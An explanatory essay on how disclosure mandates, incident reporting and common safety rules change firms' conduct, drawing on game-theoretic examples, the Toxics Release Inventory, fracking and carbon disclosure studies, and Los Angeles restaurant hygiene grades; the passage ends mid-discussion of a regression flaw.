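# Disclosure mandates, incident reporting and common safety rules: which ones change what firms do

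## How a rule changes what safety costs a firm

Governments use disclosure mandates, incident-reporting duties and common safety baselines to make firms operate more safely. A disclosure mandate legally requires a firm to publish specified facts about its products, risks or conduct, such as the chemicals a factory releases or a restaurant's hygiene grade. An incident report is an account of a harmful or potentially harmful event, sent to a regulator, a neutral body or the public. A common baseline is a minimum safety requirement for all competitors in a market, such as the rule that every carmaker must fit seat belts.

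*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) traces American disclosure mandates back to 1906, when Congress required accurate ingredient labels on food after journalists had described filthy meatpacking plants. Such mandates have since become routine. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure* (Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, 2007), reports 133 new federal rules of this type from 1996 to 2005. Lawmakers have recently extended publication and reporting duties to the developers of the most capable AI models, whose agents caused real security incidents in 2026.

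Disclosure mandates work through customers who buy elsewhere, investors who sell, neighbours who complain and regulators who inspect the firm. Incident reporting gives firms and regulators new information, which can include near misses, events that caused no harm but easily could have. Common safety rules take away the advantage a firm's less safe rivals would otherwise have.

### Two firms and one safer design

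In an example with invented numbers, two firms sell competing products and each earns 100 before safety costs. The unsafe design costs its maker 15 a year in expected accidents (the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability). The safer design prevents those accidents and costs 10. A firm without competitors would switch and save 5. But the safer product is a little slower or more expensive, so a firm that adopts it alone loses 15 in sales to its rival. That loss is the competitive penalty, meaning the sales, time or position a firm loses by being safer than its rivals, apart from the direct cost of the safety measure.

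If both firms stay unsafe, each ends up with 85. If both switch to being safe, each ends up with 90. If only one switches, it ends up with 75 (100 less 10 less 15) and its rival with 100 (100 less 15 plus 15). Each firm therefore does 10 better by staying unsafe, getting 85 rather than 75 if its rival is unsafe and 100 rather than 90 if its rival is safe. So both stay unsafe and end up with 85, although both would prefer the 90 they would get by switching together. The top row of the table shows this starting position, and each of the other rows changes one thing about it.

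| What each firm earns | Both unsafe | Safe firm, alone | Its unsafe rival | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 85 | 75 | 100 | 90 |
| Baseline with an expected fine of 12 | 73 | 75 | 88 | 90 |
| Disclosure that moves 20 of sales | 85 | 95 | 80 | 90 |
| Firms believe accidents cost them 5 | 95 | 75 | 110 | 90 |
| Outsiders bear 12 of the 15 | 97 | 75 | 112 | 90 |

The economist Thomas Schelling found the same problem among ice hockey players. His paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a 1969 Newsweek report, published after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins was hit in the head with a stick. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing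 a helmet whatever people said, but Schelling adds that viewers of the local television channel knew he didn't.

A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains the story as one of competition. A player without a helmet may see and hear slightly better, which improves his team's odds. The other team then does the same, and everyone ends up with more risk and no advantage. The columnist also says that players vote for helmet rules in secret ballots, but cites no source. Newsweek's own list of reasons included vanity and the fear of ridicule as well as the fear of a disadvantage. A rule removes all of these reasons at once, which helps the players but makes it hard to tell how much the competitive one mattered. The same difficulty arises when a firm claims that it would lose the market by being safer.

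More usefully, Schelling defines k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves than they would if nobody did. With two firms, k is 2, so an agreement is worth signing only if both join. In a larger market, k may be less than the total number of firms, so a group of careful firms can benefit from restraint even though the firms outside it benefit more. In one of Schelling's cases, the advantage of staying out grows with every new member. Whaling can be worse, because if enough ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers gains anything. Whether a baseline survives when it leaves out part of a market (foreign firms, say, or small ones) can therefore depend on how large that part is.

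A baseline also has to be enforced. A firm whose rival is safe still gains 10 by cheating, so firms comply only if the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds 10. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the fine has to exceed 50. A fine of 40 gives an expected fine of only 8, so both firms go back to the unsafe design despite the law. If inspectors catch one in two, a fine above 20 is enough.

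A disclosure mandate changes the same decision through customers, without officials having to choose a safety design. Suppose the law makes both firms publish their accident figures, and buyers respond by moving sales worth 20 to the safer firm. A firm that is safe alone now has 95, and its rival has 80. Safety is now the better choice whatever the rival does, because a safe firm gets 95 rather than 85 if its rival is unsafe, and 90 rather than 80 if its rival is safe. Any shift in sales above 10 would have the same effect.

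Once both firms are safe, neither has an advantage and no customer moves, so a researcher who looked for customers switching would find none and might wrongly conclude that nobody reads the figures. Firms often act on the reaction they expect, before any customer responds. Fung and colleagues note that US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first release figures.

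### The chain behind the 20 of sales

Everything in the disclosure case hangs on that 20. Fung and colleagues break the process that would produce it into a cycle of six steps:

1. A law compels an organisation to disclose.
2. New information reaches the public.
3. Users take it in and weigh it.
4. They act differently.
5. The organisation notices, and works out what the change means for it.
6. It responds.

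They distinguish a policy that has effects, meaning that people visibly change their choices, from one that is effective, meaning that those changes serve the law's purpose. They use the nutrition label as an example. A shopper who keeps choosing cookies by price and taste breaks the chain at step 3. A shopper who uses the label to buy cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat has changed her behaviour without reducing her risk of heart disease.

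In their account, users act on information when it is worth having, they can understand it, and it is available when and where they make the decision. Letter grades in restaurant windows, as in Los Angeles County, do well on all three counts. Workplace labels on hazardous chemicals had little impact, partly because workers had few choices about where to work and little power to change conditions.

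Disclosure can fail just as easily when people act on the information but the firm doesn't respond. A carmaker with a design cycle of three to four years can't respond quickly when buyers avoid a model that tends to roll over. A hospital that has no way to track errors or hear from patients may never learn what worried them. And a company may cut pollution to protect its reputation but ignore residents who move away, since their leaving is unlikely to affect its profits.

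A chain of five steps can easily fail even when each step is likely to work. If each step independently had a four-in-five chance of working, the whole chain would work about one time in three. Intermediaries improve the odds by sparing ordinary buyers most of the reading. Environmental groups rank factories from the published data, and magazines rate cars.

In *Targeting Transparency* (2013), Weil, Graham and Fung favor disclosure but would look for another tool where no agreed measure exists, where nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or where the agency lacks the capacity to run the system. If policymakers want a particular safety practice, a standard is more direct, because a firm can see from it whether, when and often how much to change, but has to guess these things from a drop in sales. They suggest that a ban may be better for mercury in food, since responses to a label would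 vary and leave some people exposed to an unacceptable hazard.

### What firms don't know about their own accidents

The example so far has assumed that both firms know accidents cost them 15. But serious accidents are rare, and a single firm may have seen too few to estimate their cost. Suppose the 15 comes from an accident that costs 300 and has a one-in-twenty chance of happening in any year. About 60 per cent of firms would go ten years without one, and their managers might reasonably put the expected cost at 5. An industry of twenty such firms would expect ten of these accidents over the decade, so pooling their reports would give each firm a much better estimate of the true cost.

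If each firm believes accidents cost it 5, it expects to earn 95 when all firms use the unsafe design and 90 under a common baseline, so it opposes the baseline. Once pooled reports show that the true cost is 15, it expects 85 without the baseline and 90 with it, so it wants the rule. It still wouldn't adopt the safe design on its own, because it gains 10 by being the only unsafe firm. Accidents would have to cost it more than 25 before it switched without a rule. The reports also reduce the fine needed to enforce the rule. Firms that believe the cost is 5 expect to gain 20 from cheating, so with a one-in-five chance of detection the fine would have to exceed 100, compared with 50 for firms that know the true cost.

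All this depends on people filing reports. Using incident reports to catch violators would raise the detection rate, but a firm that expects a fine for each report has a good reason to file fewer. Two protections therefore recur in reporting systems. A safe harbour is a promise that, within stated limits, nobody will punish a report made in good faith or use it against the reporter. De-identification removes the details that would show who filed a report or which firm it concerns. With these protections, the regulator gives up evidence, and customers cannot punish a firm whose name they never see.

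If the firm pays only 3 of the same 15 in harm and bystanders pay the other 12, each of the two firms has 97 when both use the unsafe design and 90 when both use the safer one. The firms now prefer the unsafe outcome they were stuck in before. Accurate reports would only confirm that preference, and neither firm would sign an industry pact to adopt the safer design. Yet that design still costs 10 and prevents 15 of harm.

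Somebody has to compel these firms to switch, through a baseline whose expected fine now exceeds 22. Making the firms liable for the bystanders' 12 would help, but it would not be enough to make them switch. It would return them to the top row of the table, where both would welcome a common rule but each still gains 10 by staying unsafe, so the baseline would still need an expected fine above 10. Publication is a weak substitute because the people with most reason to care are often not customers, and even a shift of 20 in sales would fall short of 22. Unlike hockey players who want a helmet rule to protect their own heads, firms in this position oppose a rule to protect their margins, so their opposition is poor evidence about whether the rule is worth having.

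### Safer conduct or better paperwork

Whether any of this happens in real markets is an empirical question that is hard to answer. Leuz and Wysocki (2016), who survey the research on financial reporting rules, list the difficulty of quantifying costs and benefits first among the problems they highlight. Accident rates change for reasons unrelated to the rules, and a mandate often produces the first usable figures, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

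A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change over the same period in a group that is not. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 7 per hundred workers in workplaces under the rule, and from 10 to 9 elsewhere. The estimated effect is a fall of 2, which is the fall of 3 under the rule minus the fall of 1 that would have happened anyway. The method works only if injuries would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule, and if the starting point predates the rule's influence. If firms subject to the rule acted early and injuries in their workplaces had already fallen from 10 to 8 in the year before publication began, a researcher who started measuring at the end of that year would record a fall of 1 in both groups and find no effect.

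The number of incident reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so reports can rise while events fall. Suppose an airline has 200 events in a year and its staff report 30 per cent of them, which makes 60 reports. The next year a new manager encourages reporting. Events fall to 150, but staff report 60 per cent of them, which makes 90 reports. Even if the reporting share stayed the same, the raw count would be misleading if the airline had doubled its flights. Comparisons therefore also need exposure data, such as the number of miles, flights, patients or uses, to turn counts into rates.

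Researchers can partly distinguish a rise in accidents from an improvement in reporting. They can compare the reports with outcomes that are harder to conceal, such as deaths or insurance claims. They can also split the reports by severity. A rise only in trivial events and near misses suggests that people are reporting more. Neither check is decisive, because some events go unnoticed. Fung and colleagues point out that medical errors usually happen with few people present, and that patients, nurses and even doctors may be unaware of them.

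Firms can also game a mandate by improving the reported figure without improving the safety it is meant to measure. Some US manufacturers cut their reported pollution partly by changing how they estimated it. Firms can also let risks grow in areas the mandate does not cover, a danger Weil and colleagues raise about disclosing only some aspects of safety. Reporting thresholds, which set how severe an event or how large a firm must be before a duty to report begins, can tempt whoever classifies a borderline event to call it too minor to report.

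### The general case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, is the broadest attack on disclosure. They found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, then surveyed the research on whether such mandates work. They covered loan terms, informed consent in medicine, contract small print and the warnings that police read to suspects. They conclude that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the method.

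The argument resembles the six-step chain but is less optimistic. Lawmakers have to identify a real problem, judge correctly that disclosure suits it, choose the right facts and describe them clearly. Firms have to interpret the mandate, assemble the data and comply without quietly resisting. Readers have to find the information, understand it and choose well. Each of these tasks is hard, and all of them have to go right. Readers also face many mandated disclosures at once, so they have to deal with a form that would be manageable alone alongside all the others.

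Legislatures keep passing disclosure mandates because they look cheap, with firms bearing most of the cost, and because they offend neither supporters of free markets nor supporters of personal choice. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to none. Lawmakers can also always conclude that a failed mandate needed more detail.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure mandates do harm. Required facts crowd out more useful ones. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law think they have dealt with the problem, so they drop the harder rule that might have worked. The costs of complying are largely fixed and so fall hardest on small firms, which is why New York City's calorie-labelling law covers only chains of 15 or more restaurants. Everyone pays for the information, but educated readers gain the most from it.

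*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the book that grew out of a 2010 article, says disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". This is a stronger claim than the article supports. The article accepted that very simple information can help people, and gave the Los Angeles restaurant grades as its example. It warned that lawmakers would keep adding to a simple disclosure until it stopped being simple, which is a serious concern but different from the claim that disclosure does not work.

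Eric Orts of the Wharton School replied in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach. Some of his counterexamples are weak. A passport, for instance, gives a border officer information, which has little to do with helping a shopper choose. His better point is that having to produce a figure can prompt a firm to assess itself before any outsider reads the figure, which skips most of the chain. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence is mainly about ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowers, patients and suspects under questioning. It is much less relevant to figures read mainly by regulators, investors, journalists or the firm's own managers, who read such figures as part of their jobs.

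## Public pollution figures and the Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known public pollution figures are in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a federal database of the toxic chemicals that individual American plants release each year. Reported releases fell by almost half in its first eleven years. Supporters of disclosure often cite this as proof that publication alone can make an industry cleaner.

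The inventory grew out of a 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, in which a chemical plant leaked methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. A serious but nonfatal release in West Virginia followed (Dudley 2004, *It is Time to Reevaluate the Toxic Release Inventory*), and in 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, describe the inventory as a last-minute addition to the Act that few people noticed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would have to run it, and most environmental groups took little interest. Publishing numbers looked weak beside pollution limits with penalties. But federal regulators were slow to set those limits, and by 1986 they had completed test rules for only 26 existing chemicals.

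Plants mostly report routine releases to the database, and these are generally deliberate and legal. Dudley puts accidental releases at less than 0.1 per cent of the total. A family living beside a plant can therefore look up how many pounds of solvent it vented last year, but can learn almost nothing about the chance of an accident like Bhopal.

A plant has to report if it belongs to a listed industry, employs at least ten people full time and handles enough of a listed chemical. Congress set the threshold at 25,000 pounds a year for chemicals a plant makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for chemicals it uses in other ways. Because the threshold depends on the quantity handled, a plant that lets almost nothing escape may still have to report. The plant fills in a standard form for each chemical, and EPA publishes each plant's results every year. Since Congress set these rules, EPA has more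 than doubled the number of listed chemicals, added industries such as mining and electric power, and cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100.

A TRI figure is usually based on the plant's own estimate, unlike a restaurant grade, which is based on an inspector's visit. The law lets a plant use monitoring data if it already has them and otherwise make a reasonable estimate. For instance, it can subtract the solvent in its products from the solvent it bought. Such an estimate can be badly wrong even if the plant is honest. Suppose a plant buys a million pounds of solvent, calculates that 980,000 went into its products and reports the remaining 20,000 as released. If it has overestimated the amount in its products by just 1 per cent, the true release is nearly 30,000 pounds.

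### Investors, neighbours and head offices

Investors were one source of pressure. James Hamilton found in 1995 that publishing the figures drew press coverage and lowered the market value of the companies involved. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industries. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) cites both studies, along with later research finding that published pollution figures lowered the value of neighbouring houses.

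A share price falls on the news only if the figures are worse than investors expected, so this pressure was probably strongest at the first release, when investors had no earlier figures. Konar and Cohen's result is more useful because it connects the market's reaction to what companies did next. Even so, the companies with the worst surprises may also have had the most cheap ways to cut pollution.

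Campaigners found new uses for the figures once they could put them online. In April 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that cost about $450,000 to set up and used figures that had been public for years. Graham and Miller describe how a user could type in a zip code, see and rank the local sources of pollution, and send a prewritten fax to a company's president. Almost immediately Frederick Webber, head of the chemical industry trade association behind the Responsible Care programme, warned members that they would have to make further cuts. Total releases then fell by 4 per cent in a year, twice the average rate of the previous five years, though a single year is weak evidence of an effect.

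In the 2013 version of their study, Doshi and colleagues used an expansion of the chemical list to see which plants improved fastest once they had to publish new figures. Plants improved faster if they were near their company's headquarters or near other plants with the same owner. Dowell and Toffel, in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, suggest that these plants could get expert help more easily and that their owners had more local reputation to lose. Large plants did worse than small ones only where few other establishments were nearby, perhaps because a dominant local employer can resist pressure from its neighbours.

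They also found that privately held plants outperformed those of publicly traded companies, which counts against the idea that share prices drove most of the improvement. Dowell and Toffel think private owners may be more willing to invest for the long term. Since every plant in the comparison had to report, the study shows which plants improved faster, but not how much any of them would have improved without the mandate.

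### What the fall in reported releases is made of

Graham and Miller put the fall in releases at 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999, for chemicals that plants had to report throughout. Releases fell by 37 per cent in the first five years, 10 per cent in the next five and 4 per cent in the final year. EPA officials thought the decline slowed because manufacturers had made the quick, inexpensive changes first and because the booming economy of the 1990s made further cuts harder. Production figures support the second explanation. Manufacturing output rose by 48 per cent between 1991 and 1999 while releases fell by 28 per cent, so releases per unit of output roughly halved.

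Disclosure was only one reason releases fell. Releases to air, which make up more than half the total, fell by 61 per cent over the eleven years, but Congress had also ordered new controls on toxic air pollution in 1990. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 per cent of the fall in releases to water. One closed, one cut production because demand was weak, and one installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with EPA. Publishing the figures seems unlikely to have caused any of these three changes.

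Recycling prices also affected what plants did with their waste. Between 1995 and 1998, the amount of metal waste plants sent to land disposal rose by 185 million pounds, while the amount they sent for recycling fell by 169 million pounds. EPA officials contacted some of the largest sources and learned that a major recycler had raised its prices.

Plants can also cut releases without producing less waste. Total toxic waste from manufacturing rose by 5 per cent between 1991 and 1999, while plants recycled and treated more of it. Recycling a solvent is better than venting it, but fewer than a quarter of plants reported any effort in 1999 to produce less waste.

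Dudley, who then directed a regulatory studies programme at George Mason University, makes the more basic objection that pounds released are a poor measure of risk. The total counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a carcinogen, and does not reflect whether anyone breathes it. She points out that a platter of fresh fruit contains several chemicals that would sound alarming in a list of factory emissions. Graham and Miller's figures partly address this objection. From 1995 to 1999, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16 per cent, against 7 per cent for all TRI chemicals. Within that group, though, dichloromethane fell by 40 per cent while styrene rose by 26 per cent and formaldehyde by 22 per cent, so the risk to someone living near a plant could easily have risen while the national total fell.

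### Checking the figures against monitors

The plants report all these numbers themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) tested them by comparing the air emissions that plants reported with chemical concentrations at EPA's own pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. The comparison is rough, because a monitor may be some distance from the plant and also picks up chemicals from traffic and from businesses too small to report.

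Their other test used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 per cent begin with 1, 18 per cent with 2 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Low digits are more common because a quantity has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only 11 per cent to get from 9,000 to 10,000. People who guess tend to miss this pattern. For example, a manager who favours round figures such as 500 and 5,000 produces too many numbers that begin with 5.

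De Marchi and Hamilton looked for chemicals whose monitor readings started with low digits more often than high ones, and expected plants' reports on the same chemicals to show this pattern too. The reports on lead and nitric acid did not, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

The digit test does not show whether the true figures were higher or lower, or whether the plants were dishonest or merely careless. It would also miss the error if every plant reported exactly half its true emissions, because multiplying all the numbers by the same factor does not change how closely their first digits follow Benford's law. Only an outside measurement could expose that kind of understatement, so the monitor readings are more important than the digit test.

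Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law to lead reports from before and after EPA tightened its lead rule in 2001. By this test, the reports became significantly more accurate, even though the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. Zahran and colleagues suggest that the rule's specific requirements led firms to invest in better ways of producing the figures, and that rising public concern about lead helped. Alternatively, the fit may have improved because the rule's lower reporting threshold brought in many plants with small quantities, since a wider range of quantities tends to fit Benford's law better. If the investment explanation is right, detailed instructions can make reports more accurate even where enforcement is weak.

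Errors can remain in a database this large for a long time. In 2019, EPA's inspector general thought some published figures on releases from public sewage works were inaccurate enough to issue an alert before finishing the audit, according to infoDOCKET's *Certain Toxic Release Inventory Data Disclosed to the Public Are Inaccurate* (2019).

### Fracking disclosure and river water

Researchers studying the TRI have no comparison group outside the mandate and no national figures from before it. They had both for fracking (hydraulic fracturing), in which drillers inject water and chemicals at high pressure to crack rock and release oil or gas. From about 2010, many US states began requiring operators to publish details of each newly fractured well, including the chemicals in the fluid. Most states let operators withhold trade secrets, and the rules had no penalties for false or missing reports,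 so many people doubted the rules would do any good.

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, in *Internalizing Externalities*, measured the effect of state fracking disclosure rules on rivers and streams. They combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 surface water measurements, taken from 2006 to 2019, of four substances typical of fracking wastewater (bromide, chloride, barium and strontium). Because states introduced the rules at different times, the researchers could compare changes in watersheds that already had fracking with changes in those that had none. After disclosure began, concentrations fell by between 4.4 per cent, for strontium, and 17.8 per cent, for chloride, which operators could not have achieved by changing how they filled in forms.

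A general clean-up of American rivers could have produced the same result. Leuz reports in a separate summary that the team tried to rule this out by looking at pollutants that are not specific to fracking. They also found no significant declines in areas with conventional drilling, where the disclosure rules didn't apply. These two checks alone would not rule out the effect of another fracking rule that a state introduced at the same time.

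The rate of new fracking wells dropped by about 5 per cent relative to conventional ones, which explains about 14 per cent of the fall in pollution. The rest came from less pollution per well, as operators used fewer hazardous chemicals and had fewer accidents, especially in handling wastewater.

Local pressure seems to have driven these changes. Water quality improved most in counties with more environmental groups and local newspapers, and in states where people searched more for fracking online. It also improved more where publicly listed companies owned a larger share of the wells, the opposite of what Doshi and colleagues found for toxic releases. Bonetti and colleagues think listed companies attract more scrutiny. Besides exposing firms to shaming, publishing the ingredients gives outsiders evidence they could not get before. It can help a regulator or a residents' group trace contamination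 to a particular well, which makes a spill more expensive for the operator who caused it.

### Cleaner above the threshold, dirtier below it

In 2010 EPA began requiring plants that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions, which it publishes. This Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers about 8,000 facilities and roughly half of US emissions, but it does not limit how much the facilities may emit.

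Power stations' emissions figures were already public, but they were hard to find and use. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, could therefore follow plants on both sides of the reporting threshold, using 16,075 yearly observations from 2004 to 2018. They measured tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour so that a plant would not look cleaner merely because it generated less electricity. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the reporting plants cut their emission rates by 7 per cent relative to the others. The cut was 10 per cent at plants owned by publicly traded firms, and larger still at those owned by firms in the S&P 500 index of big companies. The three researchers took this as a sign of pressure from shareholders.

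However, companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants gamed the rule. Their reporting plants got cleaner, but they raised emission rates by 25 to 56 per cent at the plants that did not have to report.

There is also some doubt about the 7 per cent, because the plants below the threshold are the comparison group and the rule seems to have changed some of them too. Suppose the rule lowered rates by 3 per cent at reporting plants and raised them by 4 per cent at the others. The estimated effect would be a fall of 7 per cent, more than twice the real improvement at the reporting plants.

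Whether the shifting cancelled the benefit depends on the size of the plants. At constant output, a reporting plant that emits a million tons a year and cuts its rate by 7 per cent reduces emissions by 70,000 tons. A small sister plant that emits 15,000 tons and raises its rate by 40 per cent adds 6,000 tons, so it would take about twelve such plants to cancel the reduction. But if the reporting plant emits only 50,000 tons, its reduction is 3,500 tons, and one small sister plant would more than cancel it.

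A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but moving a toxic chemical to a plant that doesn't publish its emissions would hurt different neighbours and leave them unaware of it. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, recommends that disclosure rules cover as much of an industry as possible. However, the smallest plants are the least able to afford the paperwork.

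### Carbon figures in British annual reports

Britain made companies, rather than individual plants, responsible for reporting. Since October 2013, the annual reports of UK-incorporated listed companies have had to state the greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. A company with many small sites therefore has to add up the emissions from all of them, and cannot lower its published total by moving emissions from one site to another.

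Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, tested the effect of the UK's carbon disclosure mandate using data from the register of the EU's carbon market rather than from annual reports. Large industrial sites in Europe already had to submit verified emissions to that register. They traced the sites to their owners and compared sites owned by listed UK companies with sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in the EU over ten years. Emissions at the UK-owned sites fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others.

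Gross margins did not change significantly. That suggests the companies found fairly cheap emissions cuts they had not made before, though a test of this kind could have missed a small cost. Companies with more sites, more industries or more emissions abroad made smaller cuts.

As with the American power stations, people could already look up the emissions of individual sites, but a single total in the annual report made a company easy to compare with its rivals. Dudley overlooked this in complaining that TRI duplicated information in permits and other government files. Grewal, in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, found that even companies that had voluntarily published their emissions cut them after the mandate. The change in a company's rank once others had to report predicted how much it cut, which suggests that managers cared how their companies compared with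 others.

Estimates of the effect vary with the data. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a cut of about 16 per cent, twice the lower estimate, but Downar and colleagues note that the paper relied on voluntarily disclosed figures and on estimates by private data firms. The samples also differ, so reporting error may not explain the whole gap, but the lower estimate is based on more reliable measurements.

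The register doesn't cover sites outside Europe, so Downar and colleagues could not rule out that companies moved emissions there, although they cite other research that found no such shift. A company can also lower its own emissions total by buying carbon-intensive parts that it used to make. The same regulations also introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the cuts.

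### The American programme in limbo

In September 2025 EPA proposed to end greenhouse-gas reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories and for natural gas distributors, and to suspend the remaining oil and gas reports until 2034 (*Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, 2025). The agency has argued that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment", as quoted in ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*. That claim is too dismissive if Yang and colleagues are even roughly right about power stations.

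EPA had not made the proposal final by late October 2026, so the duty to report remains law, but the agency has twice postponed the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions. In February it moved the deadline from March to October 2026, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), and in October it moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027 (EPA 2026). Two environmental groups sued over the second delay on October 22, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). The public still lacks the 2025 figures, which it would normally have had by now.

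Some companies that have to report want to keep the programme. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) describes businesses asking EPA to retain all or part of it because the figures help them comply with foreign laws and show customers that their products are relatively low in carbon. An official figure that rivals also have to publish is more useful to a clean firm than a claim it makes on its own.

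Several states are meanwhile expanding their own programmes. In September 2026 Washington State lowered the reporting threshold for electric power companies from 10,000 tons to zero, starting with emissions for 2027. A power company can no longer leave emissions within the state unreported by staying below the threshold, though it can still move them across the border.

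## Inspection results made public in restaurants and workplaces

Restaurant grades and workplace citations come from government inspectors, so they should be more reliable than self-reported figures, as long as inspectors remain just as strict once they know the public will see their findings.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a hygiene grade, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. County inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers would now see the results.

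An inspector starts from 100 and deducts fixed points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, while a restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its numerical score. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to require restaurants to display their cards. In cities that hadn't yet done so, restaurants still received a card but didn't have to display it.

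In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined inspection scores with restaurants' sales tax records and California hospital data. The average score rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and 1998, but a change in the scoring rules in July 1997 added about 8 points. After allowing for this and a smaller change in 1998, they estimated that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or about 5 per cent.

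Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its score did. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A restaurants, which is nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by only 0.7 per cent at B restaurants and fell by 1 per cent at C restaurants. A disclosure mandate needs this kind of shift in sales to reward safer firms.

Scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for food-borne digestive illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles County but rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. Other digestive admissions in Los Angeles rose by 2.9 per cent. Using the rest of the state and the other illnesses as comparisons, they estimated that compulsory display had cut food-borne admissions by 20 per cent. They concluded that restaurants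 must have become cleaner, because customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole fall.

The 20 per cent figure became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the illness result in 61 per cent of the adoption debates it identified.

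### The salmonella outbreak before the grades

Ho and colleagues initially trusted the result and used it to plan a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and surrounding King County. While planning the trial, they noticed that hospital admissions for food-borne illness varied too much for even a 20 per cent effect to be detected reliably. Jin and Leslie had counted between 309 and 431 such admissions a year in Los Angeles, so a 20 per cent fall meant fewer than 90 people. By comparison, a single salmonella outbreak in 2014 put about 186 Californians in hospital.

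Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered only 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to 1983–2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report, which are far more numerous. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original data began. The main source appeared to be eggs from one large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter hygiene, and salmonella fell across the region.

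Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella rate followed almost the same path as Los Angeles's and fell twice as fast in the year Los Angeles introduced grades.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles (grades from 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
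| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, yet the method produced an estimated effect just as large as in Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that had no outbreak, so the end of the outbreak in Los Angeles looked like a benefit of grading.

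The original regression also had a flaw that exaggerated the effect. Jin and Leslie meant to measure the change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles relative to elsewhere, then subtract the equivalent change for other digestive illnesses such as ulcers. But their equation allowed the two kinds of illness to follow different trends in Los Angeles but not elsewhere.

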